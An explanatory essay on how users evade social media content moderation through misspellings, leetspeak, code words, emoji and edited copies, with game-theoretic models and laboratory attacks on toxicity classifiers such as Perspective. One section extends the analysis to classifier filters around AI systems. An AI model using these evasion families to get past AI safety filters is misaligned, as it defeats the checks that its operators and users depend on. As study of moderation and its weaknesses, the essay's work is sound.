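# Evasion of social media content moderation and what it implies for AI filters

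## How automated moderation works and how users evade it

Content moderation means enforcing an online service's rules about what people may post. On the largest social media platforms, software does most of this work because no staff could read everything. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) reports billions of posts a day on Facebook and Instagram, with millions of removals, most of them automatic. A filter is any automated check that blocks, hides or demotes content, whether it is a list of banned words or a model trained on many examples.

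Evasion means changing the form of a message so that a filter misses it but readers still understand it. The best-known variety is algospeak, the substitute words and spellings that TikTok creators made famous, such as "unalive" for "kill". Evasion also matters outside social media, since AI companies now put similar classifiers around their own systems.

### One post's way through the checks

A single post can include a short video, a typed caption, a few words drawn on the screen and some hashtags. Platforms disclose little about how they arrange their checks, but Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach describe the main kinds in detail in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020).

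The simplest check compares the caption and hashtags with a list of banned words, character by character. This takes little computation, but it can flag innocent words that contain a profanity, such as "association" (an example from Gorwa and colleagues). Users who probe the list also soon work out which words are banned and write something else. Platforms still use such lists, and in May 2026 Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, advised them to combine keyword detection with other tools, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*.

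Another check compares the video itself with files already known to be forbidden. A program reduces each known file to a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for the new upload's hash in a database. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes color, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual hashes suit moderation better because they encode features that people notice, such as shapes in a picture or frequencies in a recording, and stay similar when the file changes a little.

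The best-known test of matching came in March 2019, when a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Users uploaded the video again at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, sometimes with watermarks or other edits. Facebook added hashes of about 800 versions to a database it shares with other companies. It blocked some 1.2 million copies, or 80%, at upload, but roughly 300,000 got past the automatic block.

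Hash matching can detect only files that have already been catalogued. The UK minister Ian Murray laid amended safety codes before Parliament in November 2026. His *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) lists hash matching for known child abuse images and other detection technology for previously unidentified ones. The amendments cannot take effect until a 40-day scrutiny period has passed.

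To judge new material, platforms use a moderation classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. Developers collect many posts, pay people to label each one (for example, as hate speech or not), and train the model to reproduce the labels. Simple classifiers treat a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring order and grammar. More complex ones map each word to a point in a space based on the words that usually appear around it, so that words with similar meanings are close together. Both kinds generalize from past examples, so their scores are unreliable for wording unlike any of those examples.

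Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it, sends it to human reviewers or leaves it alone. Such a system acts when the model's score for a post is above a threshold, and it can have more than one threshold. According to Gorwa and colleagues, Facebook's system for terrorist content moves posts with higher scores nearer the front of the queue for specialist reviewers, and removes a post without a human decision only if its score is very high.

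Reviewers' decisions also become labels for the next round of training. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* calls this loop vital to keeping its systems current. If a reviewer recognizes a disguise this week, the classifier may therefore recognize it later.

The newest kind of check is the LLM moderator, a large language model instructed to decide whether a post breaks a rule. Its training data includes a great deal of slang, and it can apply a new policy without people first labeling thousands of posts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes "more advanced AI systems" that can follow changing code words, emoji meanings and regional slang, with people still making the final decision on matters such as appeals against disabled accounts.

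A platform can remove the video or limit its reach. Meta describes its own approach as "remove, reduce and inform", where reducing means that the post stays up but fewer people see it. A platform can also block searches for a hashtag, so that the posts stay up but nobody finds them through the tag. Someone who gets a removal notice knows that some check caught the video, but a drop in views could be due to either a hidden restriction, which users call shadowbanning, or a lack of interest from viewers.

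### Recall, false positives and rare violations

Recall is the share of violating content that a filter catches. A false positive is a permitted post that the filter flags. Because violations are rare, no one can judge a filter without knowing both its recall and how often it produces false positives.

Suppose users publish 100 million posts a day and 0.1% of them break a rule. That makes 100,000 violating posts and 99.9 million permitted ones. A filter with 90% recall catches 90,000 of the violations and misses 10,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted posts, it produces 499,500 false positives. Only about 15% of the 589,500 flagged posts are violations.

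Even a good classifier would give the result in this example. Permitted posts outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1, so even with a small error rate, the permitted posts it wrongly flags can far outnumber the violating posts it catches. Violating content is rare on real platforms too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) name this rarity as one of the difficulties in measuring prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating content.

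That 15% is the filter's precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content acted on that actually broke the rules. A precision of 15% may be tolerable if people review every flag before the platform acts, but it is far too low for automatic deletion. For 98% of deletions to be correct while the filter still caught 90,000 violations, it could make only about 1,800 false positives a day, which means wrongly flagging fewer than 2 permitted posts in 100,000. With the same classifier, the platform can move toward that figure only by raising the threshold, which lowers recall.

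Evasion, by contrast, gives the platform a reason to lower its threshold. If users disguise half of the violating posts and the filter catches only half of the disguised ones, the platform can either accept the misses or lower its threshold to catch some of them. The first row of the table repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible numbers.

| Situation | Violations caught | Violations missed | False positives | Precision |
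|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before users adapt | 90,000 | 10,000 | 499,500 | 15% |
| Half the violations disguised, same threshold | 70,000 | 30,000 | 499,500 | 12% |
| Half disguised, lower threshold | 85,000 | 15,000 | 999,000 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold catches 15,000 more violations but adds 499,500 false positives, or about 33 for each additional violation caught. The ratio depends on the classifier, but a lower threshold increases false positives with any classifier because it flags every post in the next band of scores. That band includes some evaders and a much larger number of people who wrote something odd, joking or misspelled and broke no rule.

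Meta gives an example with three images. The first carries a false headline about public health, the second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar along the top, and the third changes two words to make the headline true. A system loose enough to treat the screenshot as a copy may also take down the corrected version, and Meta says that too aggressive a setting would affect millions of posts that broke no rule. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) accepts the same trade-off for perceptual hashes and says that a service that sets its matching to favor recall should send more of the matches to human reviewers.

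False positives can also rise when the threshold stays the same. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) points out that an adversarial attack can increase the number of enforcement actions, and if precision is unchanged, more actions mean more mistakes.

Companies sometimes raise the thresholds their filters use to remove content. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted by Kayyali in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). For less severe violations, Meta would rely more on users' reports, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*. A higher threshold reduces wrongful removals but lets more violations through. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that moderation at this scale will always involve error, so it is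 more useful to ask how much error is reasonable and which kind to prefer. The lawyer Graham Smith objects, in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), that Ofcom's proposals gave no figure for how many false positives are too many.

### The families of evasion

Most disguises exploit a particular check. The examples below are harmless and widely published. Many come from a list that Klug, Steen and Yurechko compiled from news stories and posts for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023).

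| Family | Example | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters, including leetspeak (digits or symbols in place of letters) | "le$bean" for "lesbian" | Word lists that match exact strings |
| Spelling by sound | "seggs" for "sex" | Word lists, and classifiers with no examples of the spelling |
| Substitute words | "swimmers" for vaccinated people | Word lists, and classifiers that know only the ordinary meaning |
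| Emoji and gestures | A picture of a brain for the word "brain" | Checks that read only words |
| Text inside images | A sentence drawn on the video, not typed in the caption | Checks that read only typed text |
| Edited copies | A screenshot with a menu bar added | Matching against known files |
| Variant hashtags | "seggs" as a tag | Blocks on the original tag |
| Coded hashtags | "accountant" as a tag among sex workers | Blocks on tags, and any check that lacks the group's context |

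A program that compares characters treats "$" and "s" as no more alike than "s" and "q". Engineers can add a rule that turns look-alike symbols back into letters before the comparison, which catches much leetspeak. The rule doesn't catch "seggs", because every character in it is an ordinary letter, so someone has to add the new spelling to the list or to the training data.

Substitute words are harder to detect because they look like ordinary words. When Klug and colleagues searched TikTok for 70 algospeak terms to find creators to interview, they had to exclude videos that used a term literally, such as "swimmers" for people swimming. A platform that added "swimmers" to its word list would catch some posts about vaccines, but also many about swimming. A classifier or an LLM moderator can do better if the rest of the post supplies enough context, which a four-word caption may not.

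Text inside images evades word lists and text classifiers because they process characters, while a sentence drawn on a video reaches the platform as pixels. Software can read text in images, but it requires more computing and makes its own errors. Users can then combine techniques by drawing the algospeak spelling on the screen. Creators also avoid written words altogether. In one video that Klug and colleagues reproduce, emoji and a bent wrist stand in for the word "gay".

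Hashtags, unlike captions, exist so that strangers can find a post. A lexical variant, meaning an altered spelling of a moderated hashtag that keeps its meaning, resembles the original closely enough for both newcomers and moderators to guess. A coded hashtag, an innocent-looking tag that a group uses by agreement, is much harder to detect, but newcomers have to be taught what it means. This teaching happens in public. Under a TikTok news clip with 70 million views, far-right commenters signaled to one another with emoji, numbers and symbols, and some explained to others how to use them correctly, according to VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025).

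Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) center *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* on a trade-off that evaders face. The further a message departs from its plain form, the less likely a filter is to detect it, but the fewer people can work out what it means. They mark the point at which most of the audience can no longer understand the message, and note that it shifts with how much the audience already has in common, so a close-knit group can still follow a code that would confuse the general public.

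Evasion is adaptive when people use the filter's responses to revise their approach after each failure. One creator in the TikTok interviews believed that the app had misclassified a race-related word as an insult and hidden a video as a result, so the creator tried an algospeak version of the word. That belief may have been wrong, and other creators in the same study suspected that much algospeak is meant to avoid restrictions that do not exist. Even so, a platform can hardly act on posts without revealing something about its filter to the people who write them.

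### AI filters, and two claims

An AI filter is a classifier that checks what users send to an AI system or what the system answers. An input filter scores the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter scores the answer before or while the user sees it. Either can stop the exchange. Both are separate from the model's own trained tendency to refuse certain requests. They also depend on the developer running the service, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without the developer's filters. The arithmetic of thresholds is the same as in social media moderation, because harmful requests are also a small minority.

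The mechanics suggest two claims about classifier filters, but only evidence can settle them. The first is that the filters are not durable against users who adapt. Durability here means how well a filter keeps its recall, at a tolerable rate of false positives, once users have adapted to it. In the worked example, a durable filter would still catch about 90,000 of the 100,000 violations a year later, without flagging many more permitted posts. Fillies and colleagues describe malicious bots and moderation tools as locked in "a constant game of cat and mouse". That could describe a filter that fails within weeks because nobody updates it, or one that keeps most of its recall because its owners retrain it every month.

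The other claim is that filters cause displacement, meaning that blocked harm reappears in another wording, place or service instead of going away. Of the people behind the 90,000 posts that the filter catches, some will rephrase, some will move to a private group or a rival platform, and some will give up. A count of removals doesn't show how many did each. Either claim can be true without the other. A filter might work for years on one platform while the people it blocks carry on elsewhere. Determined users might also get past a filter within a week, even if it still stops everyone who never bothers to learn the new words.

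## Theories of the contest between filters and evaders

Much of the early formal work on evasion was about email spam. Statistical filters worked well against it until spammers learned to add innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Machine-learning methods for data that changes over time don't help much, because they treat the change as independent of the filter. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) instead modeled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer reacts to the filter and the filter's designer plans for that reaction.

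### A game between spammer and designer

The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses some amount for every change made to it. Dalvi and colleagues set the gain at 20 and, in the simplest version, the loss at 1 per added word, so the spammer can add up to 20 words without losing more than the message gains. The filter is naive Bayes, a classifier that scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and flags the message if the total is above a threshold.

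If a message scores too high, the spammer looks for the changes that would bring it under the threshold with the least loss, and makes them only if the gain exceeds the loss. For example, a spammer will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

The designer can run the same calculation in reverse. For each incoming message, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into that exact message. A message that falls below the threshold only because it contains a run of innocent words then looks suspicious, because camouflaged spam would look the same.

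Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many of the spam messages each filter missed.

| What the spammer can do | Ordinary filter, original spam | Ordinary filter, altered spam | Filter that anticipates the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add words at a fixed price each | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by length | 94 | 477 | 94 |
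| Replace words with synonyms | 94 | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer adds words at a fixed penalty, the ordinary filter's recall drops from 80% to zero, and the improved filter restores it to 80%. The ordinary filter wrongly flagged two legitimate messages, while the improved one flagged none. Spammers would rarely send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like ordinary spam is more likely to be legitimate. Of these tactics, using synonyms is the closest to algospeak, and against it the improved filter recovers only to 66% recall.

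These results overstate the designer's advantage, because the designer knows the spammer's costs exactly and moves last, while the spammer is still attacking the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep playing, the game never reached an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its approach. Instead, the filter's payoff alternated between two values. The spammer pads messages with the most innocent-looking words, the filter learns from retraining that those words now occur in spam, and the spammer switches to others. Once the first words disappear from spam, they look innocent again, and the spammer can go back to them.

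The filter that anticipated changes still did better than the ordinary one in every round. So the model predicts that filters will need continual maintenance, not that they will collapse, and Dalvi and colleagues expected that maintenance to always take regular human work.

Real spammers do not know a filter's word scores. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a filter perfectly, and studied how one could learn enough to get past it. They found efficient methods for doing this against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, and showed that the methods work on spam data. An evader can therefore adapt to such a filter without inside information.

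### When a change is worth its cost

In Dalvi's game, only spammers alter their messages. On social media, people who break no rule also reword their posts to get past the filter. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that covers both groups. It opens with the example of school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to decide whom to admit. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with unread books.

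The school, which Hardt and colleagues call the Jury, publishes its rule first. The family, or Contestant, then decides whether to change what the school will see. Rejection counts as −1 for the family and acceptance as +1, so a family that would be rejected gains 2 by being accepted, and it makes a change only if the cheapest acceptable version costs less than that. The Jury's score depends on whether it correctly judged the family's original input, meaning the household before the family bought anything.

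The remedy is a stricter threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants families with at least 100 books and that any family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. With a cutoff of 100, every family that owns 60 or more gets in. With a cutoff of 140, a family with 100 books buys 40 and gets in, while a family with 99 buys none because it would need 41. The school admits exactly the families it wanted, but those with 100 to 139 books must buy books they have no use for.

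*Strategic Classification* measures only the Jury's accuracy, so this waste does not appear in its results. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) includes it and finds that making a classifier more robust to gaming widens the gap between the burdens on disadvantaged and advantaged groups. In moderation, the equivalent of buying books is rewording a permitted post to look even safer. Someone who writes about sexual health would have to do far more of this than someone who writes about gardening.

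Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the purpose of the message. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when these estimates were quite inaccurate and spammers altered their messages only a little.

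The stricter-threshold remedy works for what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs, where each version of the input has its own value and the cost of a change is the difference between two values, as with a count of books. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this "a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement", and word substitution shows why. Evaders can easily replace "sex" with "seggs" and "vaccinated people" with "swimmers", but neither replacement works for the other term. No single scale of values can give the first two substitutions a low cost and the swapped ones a high cost.

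For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a classifier close to the best possible one is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a local optimum, a classifier that no small adjustment would improve, is hard to find. These results rule out an efficient general method for computing the ideal filter in advance, but they concern the worst case, and a good filter can be enough for a platform.

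### Posts at the edge of the rules

*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of model to social media. Users gain attention by shifting a post toward a harmful trend, such as election misinformation, but incur a penalty that grows with the square of the shift. Without a filter, each user shifts the post until the added attention no longer outweighs the added penalty. With a filter, users whose own views are permitted but who would have gone too far stop at the boundary, so posts cluster just inside it.

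Ahmadi and colleagues count this as a success because the filter kept people closer to what they originally meant to say. In their simplest example, the benefit is greatest when the boundary runs through the middle of the range of opinion, where posts are densest. A more lenient boundary restrains fewer people, and a stricter one removes posts that it might have restrained. But the share of posts that stay up grows as the boundary becomes more lenient, so the platform cannot maximize both that share and the benefit.

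A post at the boundary is really milder if the filter measures meaning, because the user has toned it down. But if the filter measures spelling, the user may have written "unalive" and changed nothing else, in which case the posts piled up at the boundary are successful evasions.

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) formalizes this gap between what a filter measures and what it is for, using a model of AI-text detectors. Writers choose how much of a text to hand over to a language model and how much to edit afterward, and the detector penalizes one attribute, such as the frequency of words like "delve". In the model, the attribute rises or stays the same when writers gain access to the language model, then falls or stays the same when the detector is introduced. Jagadeesan and colleagues also found this rise and fall in the vocabulary of scientific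 abstracts.

But some writers in the model respond to the detector by using AI more. Once they edit out the telltale words, which also made the text worse, they benefit from having AI do more of the work. Under other conditions, writers use AI less and produce worse texts because they lose what it did well. A drop in telltale words can therefore accompany more AI use or less, just as a drop in a banned word on a social media platform could mean that people stopped discussing the subject or that they renamed it.

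### Attack, detect, defense, mutate

On a live platform, harm accumulates while each side works out its next move. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software that Facebook ran against phishing, fake accounts and spam, and divides the contest into four phases. By 2011 the software made 25 billion checks a day.

| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it | What the defender does |
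|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Messages spread and nobody has noticed | Attacker | Shortens it with user reports and anomaly detection |
| Detect | The platform has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker | Shortens it by building and deploying models faster |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Defender | Lengthens it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around | Defender | Lengthens it by using features that are costly to change |

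The attacker still controls the Detect phase because the messages keep spreading until the response is ready. Stein and colleagues want to make each cycle so expensive and unrewarding for the attacker that the attack stops being profitable. They do not expect to win the contest permanently.

In one case, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts to hundreds of the owners' friends. When Facebook filtered the text, the phishers inserted punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then stopped the attack by using other signals, including spam reports from users and the IP addresses that the messages came from. Phishers can easily reword a subject line, but to get new IP addresses they need a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) or proxy servers around the world. Other phishers later used both.

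For this reason, Stein and colleagues choose features by how hard they are for the attacker to change as well as by how well they predict. A text pattern that identifies today's attack perfectly may be useless tomorrow, so a weaker signal that the attacker can't easily change may be the better choice. They also put speed ahead of accuracy. In their example, a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

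Hiding the response to an attack deprives the attacker of feedback. A suspected phisher still sees the messages as if Facebook had delivered them, but the intended victims do not see them. The phisher then has no reason to change the attack.

Hardt and colleagues are more skeptical of secrecy, because information leaks and because outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that secrecy can backfire. They define the "price of opacity" as the difference in error between a classifier whose rule people have to guess and one whose rule they know, and give a condition under which secrecy produces more errors. For example, if the school keeps its cutoff of 140 books secret, a family with 120 may assume that it has enough, buy none and lose a place that the school wanted it to have.

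The two positions are partly about different people. Facebook wants phishers to fail whatever they do, so it loses nothing by confusing them, whereas the school wants some of its applicants to succeed. A social media platform has both kinds of user, so hiding its restrictions also leaves ordinary creators guessing.

### The price of disguise

The advice to use features that are hard for evaders to change is difficult to follow with algospeak. A creator posts from a genuine account on an ordinary phone, so the platform often has little to go on except the post itself. The creator can easily change the wording, but loses readers by doing so. Fillies and colleagues have measured this trade-off between evading filters and keeping readers, using language models in place of human readers.

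An evader's reach can be defined as the share of readers who understand the message multiplied by the message's chance of getting through the filter. The evader can choose among three levels of disguise. When the platform retrains its filter on examples of medium disguise, the chance that such a message gets through falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Disguise | Share who understand | Chance before retraining | Reach before | Chance after retraining | Reach after |
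|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Heavy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Before the filter is retrained, medium disguise gives the evader the greatest reach, 0.48. After retraining, the evader switches to heavy disguise, and reach falls 44% to 0.27. But the filter now catches only 10% of the evader's messages, down from 40%, so anyone judging it by recall alone would conclude that retraining had made things worse. A filter that is easy to evade can still reduce harm, as long as evading it shrinks the evader's audience.

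The gain from retraining shrinks as readers learn the new code. If heavily disguised posts have a 0.9 chance of getting through the filter, their reach returns to 0.48 once about 53% of readers understand them. Retraining therefore helps for longer if the platform learns the code before the audience does.

Harm may also fall less than reach. If the 30% who still understand are a random sample of the original audience, harm probably falls about as much as reach. But they may be the most committed members of a group, who are most likely to act on what they read. In that case, the filter has mostly protected people who were at little risk.

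### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

The term displacement comes from criminology, where researchers have long argued over whether stopping crime in one place just moves it elsewhere. The opposite effect is called diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls among places or targets that the measure did not cover.

Displacement can offset a filter's benefit or even outweigh it. The fraction of blocked harm that remains is the share that moves multiplied by how harmful it is in its new form, relative to the old one. If 60% moves and becomes 1.5 times as harmful, 90% of the blocked harm remains (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9). If it becomes twice as harmful, the result is 1.2, so the filter has increased harm by a fifth of what it blocked. With 60% moving, the filter has no net effect if the new form is about 1.67 times as harmful.

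Here too, recall alone doesn't determine how much a filter reduces harm. If a filter catches 90% of all harm but 90% of what it catches comes back through displacement, total harm falls by only 9%. Diffusion would make the reduction larger, for instance if some people gave up on posts that the filter would have missed. Studies of platforms that banned whole communities have tried to measure displacement, but criminologists have been collecting evidence on it for much longer.

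In the best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a crime harder or less rewarding in a particular setting. They concluded that displacement was the exception. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down their findings by type of displacement. The online equivalents in the table are only rough analogies.

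| Type of displacement | Online equivalent | Times examined | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (another place) | Another platform or a private group | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense (another crime) | A different kind of violation | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target (another victim) | Harassing someone else | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical (another method) | New wording, or text in an image | 49 | 22% | 12% |
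| Temporal (another time) | Posting at another hour | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In a subsample of 13 studies that allowed a comparison, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in crime, so the measures still had some net benefit. These figures are evidence against the idea that blocked harm always reappears in full.

The figures are less reassuring about filters than the bottom row suggests. About two-thirds of the diffusion findings come from studies of nearby places. Without the spatial figures, displacement appears in 28% of examinations and diffusion in only 17%. Tactical displacement, which most resembles algospeak, has the least evidence of any type except temporal displacement, with 11 findings of displacement and 6 of diffusion.

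The coding was also loose. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak to settle the question. Researchers also cannot see some displacement, because offenders may move to an area that supplies no data or switch to a crime that is hard to detect (the guide's example is internet fraud).

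The reasons offenders stop or carry on may be more useful for thinking about filters than the averages. The guide lists three influences: how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives and how close those alternatives are. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. After police closed off a street prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade, which they had taken up only because it was an easy way to make money. Career criminals and people with an addiction are more likely to find another way to offend.

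By that reasoning, a filter should stop many people who post something forbidden on impulse, but few who sell something or belong to an organized group. However, distance protects a filter less than it protects a neighborhood, because a rival app takes a minute to install and people explain new code words in public comments. But an evader who leaves a large platform may lose most of their audience.

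According to the guide, diffusion occurs because offenders don't know how far a new measure extends and overestimate the risk. Something similar may happen when creators avoid subjects because of restrictions they only suspect. If the posts they give up would have broken a rule, their uncertainty has prevented harm that the filter might have missed. Otherwise, it has suppressed permitted speech, which no count of false positives will include because it was never posted.

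## Laboratory tests of moderation classifiers

In a laboratory, researchers can give a filter the same message in plain and disguised form, so they know what it misses. This is much harder with live posts, because the best disguises go unnoticed. Many early tests of moderation classifiers dealt with misspelling, and three of the best known included Google's Perspective API.

### Misspelled insults

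Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service for websites. It scores each comment a site sends it from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) puts its peak use at 500 million requests a day.

Soon after the launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017) took nine sample phrases from the product's website, such as "It's stupid and wrong", and altered the insulting words. They doubled or swapped letters, or put a dot or spaces inside a word. The toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. The researchers needed only the public demonstration page. An alteration that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an evader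 could build a dictionary of alterations.

With nine hand-altered phrases, Hosseini and colleagues proved that evasion was possible, but not how often it would succeed. They noticed that Perspective handled random misspellings fairly well. However, it also gave high toxicity scores to harmless phrases. When they inserted "not" into the same phrases, turning an insult into its denial, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%.

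A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, repeated the test with the same phrases and alterations. The altered phrases now scored 72% on average, up from 14%. The scores for the unaltered phrases rose only from 85% to 94%, so Jigsaw had evidently improved the model's handling of misspelled words. Gröndahl and colleagues then removed the spaces from each phrase and added the word "love". All nine scores fell below 40%, the threshold below which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

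The main experiment tested seven hate speech classifiers from academic research. The researchers automatically altered hateful posts in six ways, then retrained each classifier with altered copies added to its training data. The table shows F1 scores for two of the seven classifiers. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Alteration | Word-based classifier | After retraining | Character-based classifier | After retraining |
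|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | | 0.75 | |
| Swapped letters | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Leetspeak | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

A word-based classifier treats every word missing from its training data as the same unknown word. A sentence without spaces therefore becomes a single unknown word, and retraining helps only if the identical sentence appears again. A character-based classifier looks at short runs of letters, most of which a misspelling leaves unchanged. Gmail has since adopted a text model built to withstand altered characters. Adding innocent words, as spammers had long done, made both types of classifier less accurate, even though the added words don't make a hateful sentence less hateful.

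Retraining worked well against most of these alterations, but the tests favored the defender. The researchers retrained each classifier against an attack they had just designed, and the attacker could not respond. The designer in Dalvi's spam game had the same advantage, but only until the game continued into further rounds.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a more systematic test, *HateCheck*. It has 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each testing one ability, such as recognizing a threat or a reclaimed slur. The researchers chose the groups partly through interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. In December 2020 they tested Perspective, which caught 98.6% of plain expressions of hatred, 88.7% of hateful texts with swapped letters and 68.2% of those in leetspeak. Two classifiers built on BERT, a language model then close to the state of the art, caught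 only 48% and 44% of the hateful texts in leetspeak.

Misspellings now fooled Perspective only some of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 96% of denials such as "No Muslim deserves to die", almost four years after Hosseini and colleagues had reported the problem with "not". It also flagged more than 80% of the texts that quoted or described hate speech in order to condemn it. A developer can train a model to handle misspellings by automatically misspelling old training posts and keeping their labels. But to handle denials, a model has to learn how words combine, and Röttger and colleagues concluded that all the classifiers they tested relied too much on particular keywords.

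Jigsaw plans to keep Perspective running until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone toxicity tool has fallen. People replying on the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, point Perspective's users toward general-purpose language models.

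Hartmann and colleagues discuss several other replacements. Detoxify is an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw released, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight LLM moderators.

They also warn against comparing Perspective's results across years, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of texts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Published results on such a service, whether they report a successful attack or good performance, can go out of date without notice.

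The newer classifiers are not clearly harder to evade. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of OpenAI's moderation model on hate speech written by language models. They repeated the automated attacks of an earlier study, which included copying a classifier to practice on the copy. The newer model withstood the attacks only slightly better. Another language model labeled most of the texts, and its labels matched people's on 88% of the 900 texts checked.

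### How much disguise a reader can follow

In the early attacks on Perspective, researchers assumed that people could still read the altered text. Fillies and colleagues tried to measure both sides of the evader's trade-off described earlier. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that the language model GPT-4o classified them as misinformation. GPT-4o then picked out the six words in each statement that had most influenced its classification.

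A researcher altered those words one at a time, starting with the most influential, until about half of the statement had changed. Seven strategies, each applied at five levels, produced 700 variants. The researcher then tested seven language models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and Grok, in two roles. As moderators, the models classified each variant as containing misinformation or not. As readers, they tried to restore the altered words, and passed if the result was at least 95% similar to the original.

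Fillies and colleagues use the term "majority understandable modulation" for the point where most of an audience loses the meaning. To find it, they fit an S-shaped curve to each reader's results and note how many words can change before that reader fails on half of the statements. They use the same kind of curve to find a halfway point for detection. The table shows both points for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

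| Strategy | Words changed when half escape detection | Words changed when half become unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Spelling by sound | 5.2 (beyond the range tested) | Not reached |
| Unfamiliar misspelling | Not reached | Not reached |

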